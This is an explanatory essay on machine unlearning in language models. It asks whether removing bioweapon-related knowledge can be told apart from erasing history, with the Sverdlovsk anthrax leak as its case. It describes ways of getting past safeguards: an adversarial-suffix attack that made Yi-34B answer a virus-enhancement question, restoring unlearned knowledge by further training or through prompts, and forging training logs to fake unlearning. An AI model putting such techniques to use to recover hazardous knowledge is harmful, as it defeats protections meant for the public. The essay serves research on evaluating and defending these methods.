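# Telling the removal of hazardous knowledge from the erasure of history in AI models

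## What it means to make a model forget, and why the purpose matters

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen material. Privacy law gave researchers their first reason to attempt it. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and a company that has already trained a model on those data cannot comply just by deleting them from a database. More recently, AI developers and safety researchers have taken up unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that gives real help in causing mass harm, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon.

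The procedure works on any subject. An engineer supplies a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. The forget set might contain laboratory protocols for a dangerous virus, or every available account of a massacre or of an accident that a government does not want discussed. The second use is historical erasure, which means making a documented event unavailable because it is politically inconvenient. Can someone who examines the finished model tell whether the procedure removed hazardous knowledge or erased history?

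### How a language model holds knowledge

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate, for a given text, the probability of each word that might come next. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares these probabilities with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The developer could then delete the text and the model would work just as well, because its answers about chemistry or the French Revolution now depend on the weights.

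A model contains no file of the data to delete. The philosopher Floridi (2023) writes in *Machine Unlearning* that the system has learnt from the data but "does not hold the data". Nor is a single fact found in one place. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of the association between Joe Biden and the US presidency, which appears in news articles, books, text messages and blog posts. Anyone who wants a model to unlearn it must deal with all of those texts and decide how much the request covers. Liu asks, for example, whether forgetting Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat.

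Finding the relevant texts is itself a research problem. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing a song or a book. The requester does not know which documents, quotations or near-duplicates support the behaviour in a corpus of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the choice of forget set, the texts selected for unlearning, determines both what a model can unlearn and what else is damaged.

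The clean solution would be to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted material, and formal definitions of unlearning use that retrained model as their standard. But retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out. Practical methods therefore start from the finished model and adjust it. The most direct of them, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, nudging the weights so that the real next word becomes less probable. On its own this can wreck the rest of the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the usual remedy, which is to minimise a sum of two terms:

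$$L_f + \lambda L_r$$

Here $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set, $L_r$ falls as the model's performance on the retain set gets closer to what it was originally, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$ relative to $L_f$. Neither term depends on what the material is about, or on why someone put it in one set rather than the other.

Separating the two sets is harder than the formula suggests. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that knowledge inside a model is entangled, so the side effects of removing some of it are hard to predict. It also warns that a model may rebuild a lost capability, such as knowing how to make a chemical, by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. A model probably can't recover a historical event this way, because general knowledge of the Soviet Union doesn't reveal what happened in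 a particular city on a particular day. If so, a bare historical fact may be easier to erase permanently than a dangerous skill.

### Four places to withhold knowledge

Unlearning acts on the weights, which are only one of four places where a developer can intervene.

The earliest point at which a developer can remove knowledge is the training data. In data filtering, the developer leaves material out before training so that the model never learns it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that users may put filtered knowledge back through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Filtering can also happen without any decision by the developer, since a model that learns only from a censored press will lack whatever the censors cut.

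Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Yi-34B, an openly available model, refused when Li and colleagues asked it a question about making influenza more dangerous. They then ran an automated search for a string of nonsense to append to the question, and after 50 steps the model began to answer. When they attacked an unlearned version of the model in the same way, 2,500 steps produced only gibberish. A second question, about hacking, went the same way. These two examples illustrate the difference between a refusal and a change to the weights, but they don't measure how large that difference usually is.

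The last place is outside the model. Separate programs can screen users' questions and the model's answers. An operator can block users in one country or add a hidden instruction to each conversation. For example, Liu observes that one can simply ask a capable model to pretend it has never heard of Harry Potter. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the base model, the version from before unlearning. None of these measures restrict someone who can download the weights and run the model privately.

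These four interventions can look identical to a user, who asks a question and gets no useful answer. When a Chinese model fails to answer questions about politically sensitive history, the user can't tell from that alone which of the four is responsible.

### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the model and somebody would have to teach it again, while suppression means that the knowledge is still there but does not normally appear in the model's answers. Refusals and outside filters suppress knowledge. Data filtering keeps the model from learning it in the first place, so there is nothing to remove. Unlearning is harder to classify because it is meant to remove knowledge but often falls short of doing so.

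Experts disagree on how to classify RMU, the best-known method. Li and colleagues, who introduced it, present it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. RMU disturbs the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, when that text is hazardous. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what they are intended to do, and they list RMU under suppression because, in their view, it controls behaviour but leaves internal traces of the knowledge. They add that many methods that do aim at removal may in practice only suppress. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that neither a refusal nor a change in the weights is enough to establish removal.

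Whether a model must lose knowledge or only stop expressing it depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand true removal, whereas suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. That seems reasonable while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, but much less so once the weights are public and anyone with the skill can look for the suppressed knowledge. For history, suppression is preferable to removal, because a determined researcher might still recover a suppressed event. Barez and colleagues remark that legal frameworks treat deletion as all or nothing, while in a real model it is a matter of degree.

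### Floridi's distinction and his warning

Floridi had drawn a similar distinction in 2023, one that applies beyond language models. Information can become unavailable because someone has deleted it, or merely inaccessible because someone has blocked the way to it. His example of the first is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that Britain's data regulator ordered to delete its data. His example of the second is Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who in 2014 won a European court ruling that Google must leave information about his financial history out of its search results. The information stayed available, and anyone with a virtual private network (a service that disguises a user's location) could still find it.

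Blocking is easy to do and easy to reverse. It had seemed the only choice for a trained model short of scrapping or retraining it, and Floridi welcomed unlearning as a way to make private or copyrighted information truly unavailable. But he warned that autocrats or criminals could use the same capability for censorship and propaganda, and that at scale it could amount to "a massive *damnatio memoriae* of 1984 proportions". The Latin phrase refers to the Roman practice of striking a disgraced person from the public record.

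The warning is a short passage near the end of a short article, and it is a prediction with no case to support it. Floridi also considers only information that is legal in itself, takes his examples from privacy and copyright, and sets secrecy and security aside, so he never has to compare a censor's request with a biosecurity officer's. He says the difficulty is deciding what counts as undesirable, but he offers no test for it. His remarks on cost are still useful. If blocking is so much cheaper than unlearning that it may crowd it out for privacy, censors face the same difference in cost and would probably begin with blocking too.

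### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

A Cold War anthrax leak shows why the two purposes are hard to separate. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), an account assembled with declassified documents, reports that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. The wind carried the spores south across a district of factories and houses. The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives had they known.

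Officials blamed tainted meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital and public health records, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites reports that the agency destroyed most of them. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt ran a vague story in October 1979. US intelligence analysts then rechecked their satellite images from that spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. Moscow held to the meat story for more than a decade, with some success. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, called the meat explanation "completely plausible" in 1988.

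The story was discredited after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and was now president of Russia, said in May 1992 that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Meselson took a team to the city that June. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they worked around the missing records with family interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and archived weather data. They mapped where the patients had been in the daytime and found that nearly all had been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the compound to the southern city limit. Livestock had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April and seldom again that month.

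They counted 66 deaths. They started with the Russian government's compensation list of 68 names, dropped three people with doubtful diagnoses, and added one unidentified man. Other estimates are higher, and nobody can settle the number without the hospital records. The denials continued, and in 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defence told an interviewer that the most likely explanation was a plot to discredit the institute.

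Sverdlovsk is thus both a covered-up accident and part of the history of biological weapons. Li and colleagues' test of hazardous knowledge has a category for historical bioweapons and bioterrorism, and includes some questions on anthrax. For biology, their forget set consists of the scientific papers from which they wrote the questions, and they used keywords to keep related topics out of the retain set. Such a sorting could easily misclassify an article like Meselson's, which records the dead and where they worked but also models how a cloud of spores spreads and discusses infectious doses. A careful engineer might put it in a forget set in good faith, while an official who wanted the accident forgotten might do the same and give biosecurity as the reason.

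### Four questions

Asking whether a change to a model was safety work or censorship involves several questions, and different evidence is relevant to each.

A model that cannot answer questions about Sverdlovsk may have been trained on little text about it. To show that someone removed the knowledge, an investigator needs either the base model for comparison or an unlearning trace, which is a measurable sign in the model's answers, activations or weights that it has undergone unlearning.

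What a model has forgotten can help show why the material was removed. A model might lose the technical detail of producing and dispersing anthrax spores but still give the date, place and death toll of the 1979 Sverdlovsk leak, and explain that Soviet officials falsely blamed contaminated meat. If it keeps the technical detail but loses the history, biosecurity is a poor explanation for the removal. If it has lost both, the purpose is harder to judge, because a carelessly chosen forget set (the data that defines what the model should forget) could leave the same gap as one chosen to hide the history.

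One way to measure how deeply knowledge was removed from a model is a relearning test, which checks how little further training brings it back. The depth of removal does not show why the knowledge was removed, because a biosecurity team and a thorough censor would both want it gone for good.

A model's weights do not record whether there was a good reason for a removal. Xu and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they set out what a removal request should specify: its target, authority, granularity, regime, scope, policy and time horizon. They distinguish between the parties who request, authorise and carry out a removal, which most technical work does not do. But their list does not include the justification, and authority is not a substitute for it, since the KGB officers who took away the hospital records presumably had orders too. Evidence about the reason has to come from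 outside the model, from the request itself and any rules that the people who approved it had to follow.

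## Formal theory: what a proof of unlearning can certify

Computer scientists have defined unlearning mathematically and can prove that some algorithms meet the definition. Such a proof is the strongest evidence a developer could offer that a model has lost the influence of certain data. But the definition comes from privacy research, and a proof based on it covers less than either a biosecurity officer or a historian would want to know.

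### The standard definition

Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same texts produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the range of models that unlearning might produce with the range that retraining might produce.

Call the training data $D$, the forget set $D_f$, and everything else $D_r$. A training algorithm $A$ turns data into a model. An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the trained model and the two sets and returns a new model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the usual condition, borrowed from a branch of privacy research called differential privacy:

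$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D_r) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta$$

This must hold for every set $S$ of possible models, and also with the two probabilities swapped. $S$ can be the set of models with any property a test might check, such as correctly dating the Sverdlovsk leak to 2 April 1979. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance. When both are zero, unlearned models are statistically identical to retrained ones. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and they call anything looser approximate unlearning.

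Suppose that 2% of the models retrained without certain articles guess the right date. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the share of unlearned models that give the right date can be at most $0.02 \times e^{0.1} + 0.001 \approx 0.0231$. The swapped inequality gives a lower limit of about 0.0172, so the guarantee is tight, with the share between 1.7% and 2.3%. If $\varepsilon = 5$, the multiplier rises from about 1.105 to about 148, and the upper limit is close to 3. Since no probability exceeds 1, that limit would allow every unlearned model to give the right date.

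Unlearning is judged against a model retrained without the forget set, and that model may still be able to produce the information. If the forget set contains a hundred articles about the leak but omits a book that also covers it, perhaps 90% of retrained models will still give the date. An exact unlearning algorithm must then leave 90% of its models able to give it too. The same applies to a weapons recipe that also appears in a training document left out of the forget set.

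Exact unlearning is possible without retraining everything. A developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. Deleting an example then means retraining only the model that learned from it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can apply this scheme to a model trained in the ordinary way, and that it is very expensive at the size of today's generative models. Most proofs for approximate methods assume a convex loss, meaning that the error training tries to reduce has a single valley, which isn't true of neural networks.

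Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested unlearning methods with and without a valid proof. For those without one, they set aside 4,500 images, added a random half to the training data, trained a small image classifier, and then had it unlearn that half. An auditor who knew how the training worked but saw only the unlearned model had to guess which of the 4,500 images had been in the training data. If unlearning works, the guesses should be little better than chance, and more accurate guesses imply a larger $\varepsilon$. For gradient ascent followed by further training on the retained images, the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 79.5, which means a multiplier above $10^{34}$ and no useful guarantee. For a method whose proof covers convex losses, and so does not apply to this network, the lower bound was 142.5. Two algorithms whose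 proofs do cover neural networks passed a similar audit, with very small lower bounds.

These models were small, and gradient ascent looked far better on a text model trained on Shakespeare, where the lower bound was only 0.17. A low bound can also mean that the audit was too weak. Still, RMU and the other methods that developers try on hazardous knowledge have no such proof, so nobody can yet issue most of the certificates discussed here for a large language model.

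### The same certificate for any forget set

Suppose a developer did have a certified algorithm, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and a model trained on both laboratory protocols for anthrax and accounts of the Sverdlovsk leak. The definition that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use requires the inequalities to hold "for every forget set" within the training data $D$. The protocols and the accounts are both part of $D$, so the guarantee holds with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ whether a biosecurity team submits the protocols for removal or an official submits the accounts.

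The proof, like the formula that practical methods minimise, does not depend on what the texts are about or why someone chose them. The two certificates can differ only in the forget set they name. An outsider who reads the documents in that set may well learn something about the motive, but a list of those documents would be just as informative without the proof.

A strong certificate could even help a censor. $S$ can stand for any test, including one designed to detect tampering, so exact unlearning would leave no trace in the finished model that could distinguish it from one that had never seen the accounts. An investigator who also has the base model is in a better position, because the definition restricts only what can be learned from the unlearned model alone. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention earlier attacks that inferred or even reconstructed the deleted examples by comparing the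 models from before and after unlearning.

### Different data, same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer cannot prove unlearning by showing the model's weights alone, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

Their argument starts from the way training programs use batches. At each step the program averages the changes that a batch of examples calls for, and applies the average. Take a model with a single weight. One batch contains examples that would raise it by 1 and by 5, another has examples that would raise it by 2 and by 4, and both batches raise it by 3. Nobody who sees only the result can tell which batch produced it. Real models have far more weights, so the match is only approximate, but bigger batches bring it closer. If $\sigma^2$ measures how much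 the changes vary between examples, the average over a batch of $b$ examples lies at least a distance $t$ from the overall mean with probability at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,t^2}$$

As $b$ grows, nearly every batch pushes the weights in nearly the same way, and one can stand in for another.

Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging, and they tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took training steps that had used a particular image, drew random batches without that image, and kept the batch whose effect was closest to that of the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights within about $10^{-6}$ of the original weights. The weights stayed within $10^{-4}$ even when the batches were drawn from only a sixtieth of the data. A developer could therefore claim to have unlearned the image by handing over a training log in which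 it never appears, without changing the model.

They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm. This applies to certified algorithms too, since a proof about an algorithm is no use if the developer didn't run that algorithm.

For historical erasure, forging mainly undermines claims about particular documents. The experiment replaced one image of a digit with other images of digits, and the theorem likewise assumes both datasets come from the same source. A substitute for one article about a massacre might be another article about the same massacre. Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows that texts on unrelated subjects could teach a model what happened there. A developer who left an account out of training might also forge a log that includes it.

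The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sorts methods for checking unlearning from the outside into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters. In practice nobody has the retrained model to compare with, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes testing the model's outputs for statistical independence instead. That would make a removal easier to verify, whatever the subject. But *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two procedures that let a dishonest developer pass the existing kinds of check while keeping the information it claims to have deleted.

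The dishonest party modeled in this research keeps data and claims to have deleted it. A censor is more likely to remove an event and deny that anything is missing, which a check for leftover data won't detect.

### Checking a record of the training run

If the claim has to be about the process, an auditor needs a reliable record of that process. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a trusted verifier a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

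The verifier can rerun a few stretches of training and see whether the results match the next checkpoint. This takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well compared with similar texts it wasn't trained on. The verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the texts the developer says were used just before it.

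They also remove the choices that forging depends on by requiring the developer to compute the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single document completely reshuffles the order, so the developer can't choose convenient batches. Their main experiment used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Running the new tests on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting reruns.

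How much a transcript would reveal about missing history depends on how it went missing:

- **The developer unlearned it and recorded the step.** The forget set is in the transcript and the verifier can read it. This is the easiest case.
- **The developer unlearned it and left the step out.** A large jump in the weights would look suspicious. But the authors acknowledge that their methods miss small changes to the weights, and also modest amounts of undeclared training data confined to a few stretches. A light unlearning step might get through.
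- **The developer listed the accounts but never trained on them.** The cheaper test could detect that 5% of a stretch was missing. In their experiment that is roughly 25 million tokens, probably far more than such a collection contains about Sverdlovsk. A verifier who already suspected a particular event could test the documents about it instead of a random sample, but they did not try this.
- **The developer filtered the accounts out beforehand.** The transcript starts with the data that were left. A verifier could confirm that it contains nothing on Sverdlovsk, but not whether someone had removed the accounts or had never collected them. That would take a separate record of the filtering, or the original collection to compare.

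The tests are heuristics, not proofs, as Choi and colleagues say. The defence against forging does not work for reinforcement learning because the data don't exist in advance. The verifier must also see the developer's confidential data and weights. If the verifier answers to the government that wants the event forgotten, a truthful transcript may never reach anyone else.

### Knowledge without a clear boundary

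So far the forget set has been a list of documents. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unlearning for privacy, where someone can identify the data to remove, from unlearning for content regulation, where a developer wants a model to lose a piece of knowledge regardless of which texts it came from. The formal definition was made for privacy. Removing hazardous knowledge and erasing history are both content regulation, so to apply the definition to them, someone must first decide which documents belong in the forget set.

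Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw something very like him, because people had uploaded their own photographs that included him. Filtering more broadly can remove too much. School chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, so a developer who removed everything that leads to those formulas would have to remove school chemistry.

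Historical events are easier to delimit because they have names and dates. A censor could still miss a memoir that mentions the event in passing, or remove a whole city's history to be safe.

Even a perfect list might not be enough, because users can put knowledge back. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model that knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat. A developer removes every trace of tigers, but the model still knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who explains in the prompt that some cats are big and striped can then discuss tigers with it as before. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and stress that it works even against exact unlearning. They conclude that developers will need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They argue from illustrations and don't measure how often ununlearning succeeds.

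This trick helps someone seeking a dangerous substance more than someone asking about the Sverdlovsk leak, as does the recombining of harmless knowledge that Barez and colleagues warn about. The person asking about Sverdlovsk could paste an account of the leak into the prompt only if they already had one.

There is also disagreement about what counts as unlearning. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, distinguish three senses of the term: never knowing something, or forgetting it exactly; forgetting it imperfectly; and knowing it but not acting on it. They argue that people who ask for unlearning may be entitled to different kinds of it. If a chatbot falsely links a man to fraud, he would expect the link to disappear, but approximate methods may leave traces of it. Citizens whose government has collected data on their movements could object to the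 collection itself, even if the government promised never to use the data.

Developers often say that retraining is too expensive to offer. In response, Aslam and colleagues point to Stability AI, which retrained its image generator Stable Diffusion without explicit pictures but left in the work of artists who had objected. Copies of the older version still circulate online. This weakens retraining as a remedy for anyone the older version harmed, but it helps protect history because those copies can preserve what a new model has lost.

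They recommend that developers state which sense of unlearning they are pursuing and which goal justifies it. This comes closer to addressing purpose than anything in the mathematics does. But they write mainly on behalf of people who want something forgotten, and they raise the danger that powerful actors might use unlearning to bring about "digital amnesia" only in their list of open questions.

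### Could a definition include purpose?

A defender of the formal approach could answer that the definition doesn't have to apply "for every forget set". A narrower definition might permit only some forget sets, such as documents that a panel of biologists has classed as hazardous. An algorithm would reject any other request, and a certificate would then show that the panel had classed the material as hazardous.

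This is mathematically sound, but it restricts content rather than purpose. A biosecurity officer and a censor might both submit Meselson's article on Sverdlovsk, and any rule based only on the documents must treat both requests the same way. Requiring a written reason doesn't solve the problem, because a digital signature can prove that an official gave biosecurity as the reason but not that the official meant it.

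A restriction on content would still be worth having. It would stop a request to remove survivors' testimony that contains no technical detail, and it would force a censor to hide behind material that is at least arguably dangerous. A definition could go further and name a protected set $P$, such as standard accounts of documented atrocities and accidents, that must remain in the data:

$$P \subseteq D_r$$

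The unlearned model would then have to resemble one trained with those accounts included. The condition also rules out filtering out the accounts before training, because $P$ can't be in $D_r$ if it was never in $D$. A developer could still train the model afterwards to refuse questions about the events, or block the answers with a separate program.

Somebody has to decide what belongs on each list, because the mathematics does not determine it. A government that wanted an accident forgotten could classify accounts of it as hazardous and leave them out of $P$, and the resulting certificate would still be valid.

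## Controlled experiments: removing hazardous knowledge and testing whether it is gone

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has unlearned something, so researchers test for it. They question the model before and after the attempted removal, then try to bring the knowledge back. Most of this work concerns biology and hacking, but a smaller group of experiments applies the same methods to famous people, novels and news articles.

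### WMDP and RMU

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its first version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%. Questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous to publish, so the experts who wrote the test asked about related knowledge, such as a laboratory technique that a weapon-maker would need to learn first. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous material.

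RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. The engineer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Call their activations at one chosen layer $M_{old}$ and $M_{new}$. When the second copy reads a passage $x_f$ from the forget set, training pushes its activations toward a random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{new}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

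When it reads a passage $x_r$ from the retain set, training holds its activations close to those of the original:

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{new}(x_r) - M_{old}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Training minimises $L_f + \lambda L_r$ and changes the weights in only a few layers. Whenever the text concerns a hazardous subject, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the answer becomes incoherent. The vector $u$ is unrelated to biology, so an engineer could use the same one to disrupt the model's processing of passages about a famine.

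The first version of the method, called CUT, used a different target. It pushed activations in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice at, say, bioterrorism from a prompt calling it an expert. Li and colleagues obtained these scores with that version:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
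| Zephyr-7B, unlearned | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, unlearned | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

MMLU tests 57 subjects, so its average score doesn't show which subjects the removal damaged. Zephyr retained its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. It had lost introductory material that any student might ask about.

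The retain set is part of the problem. Li and colleagues built one from biology texts, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts too similar to the forget set taught the model what it was meant to lose. This makes it hard to protect ordinary virology without also protecting some hazardous virology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. Histories of accidents with pathogens, like introductory virology, are probably close to the forget set and missing from the retain set, but the experiment did not measure how unlearning affected the model's knowledge of them.

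*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. The WMDP biology questions used to test removal also contain clues to their answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that knew no virology but was otherwise intact might use such clues to score well above the 25% expected from guessing. A score near 30% may therefore mean that the method has disrupted how the model answers, as well as what it knows.

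### Negative Preference Optimization

Gradient ascent can wreck a model because it has no natural stopping point. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It comes from a family of methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only the rejected ones, which here are the texts to forget. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ from the forget set, it minimises

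$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_{new}(y \mid x)}{p_{old}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{old}$ and $p_{new}$ are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to the answer, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Once $p_{new}$ is far below $p_{old}$, the loss flattens out and training stops lowering $p_{new}$. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon this happens.

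NPO's brake does not always prevent damage to the model. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested NPO on the WMDP biology questions and found an accuracy of 26%, almost exactly chance. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When asked to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish. The WMDP score alone would make this look close to a perfect result.

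### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned hazardous biology would be harder to corrupt than one that had unlearned it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To choose which documents to remove, they had another language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and deleted about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

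The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the papers the filter was built to exclude, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training throughout. Earlier safeguards, applied after training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

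One comparison in this study shows the difference between suppressed and missing knowledge. The team took models treated with Circuit Breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The treatment quickly stopped working, although the text taught no hazardous biology. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models, which had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

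The filtered models still answered questions about a relevant paper well when the researchers put its abstract in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied a text. The models were small by current standards, and the tests covered only biology.

The team went further and trained models on false biology, which an AI model produced by rewriting the forget set with errors. This did not convincingly improve the results and often raised the scores. They suspect that the documents, altered one at a time, never added up to a coherent false belief. A government that repeats one official story in thousands of documents might have more success.

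O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, but works poorly on general tendencies such as rudeness. A little-reported massacre fits the first description at least as well as virology does. Their strict filter may well have removed some history by accident. "Pathogen" is on its list of terms, and an account of a germ-weapons accident could easily contain two terms from that list. Outsiders can't check, because the team withheld the filtered training data as a precaution.

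Companies disclose much less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Researchers used a classifier to find and remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of an openly released model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. They have commercial and legal motives for this secrecy, but it would also hide any removal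 of history by their filters.

Newer methods remove smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this had the same effect on medical text as cutting training computation 7,000-fold. Such a filter could remove two sentences about a massacre from a long history of a city and leave the rest.

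*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines what a model learns about a subject to a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later delete. In a test on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to neighbouring subjects than filtering did. The most recent of these studies, *DETER* (2026), investigates whether a developer can use the excluded documents during training to make it harder to teach the model the subject later. If that works, it would protect an openly released model against would-be weapon-makers, but it could also make a censored model hard to repair.

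### Relearning

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) is the most systematic study of how easily unlearned material comes back. The researchers used six methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to make the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. They then briefly retrained it on no more text than the forget set contained.

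The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent lowered this to between 58% and 65%, depending on its strength. One pass of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to between about 75% and 79% for all six methods.

Much larger losses were also temporary. When the team sent 100 requests one after another, gradient ascent at a moderate setting cut accuracy to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Relearning brought the scores back up to 80.0% and 65.0%. NPO's brake limited the damage at the same setting, leaving accuracy at 51.0% and 52.3%. At a much higher setting, gradient ascent broke the whole model, taking both scores to zero, and relearning could raise them only to about 2%.

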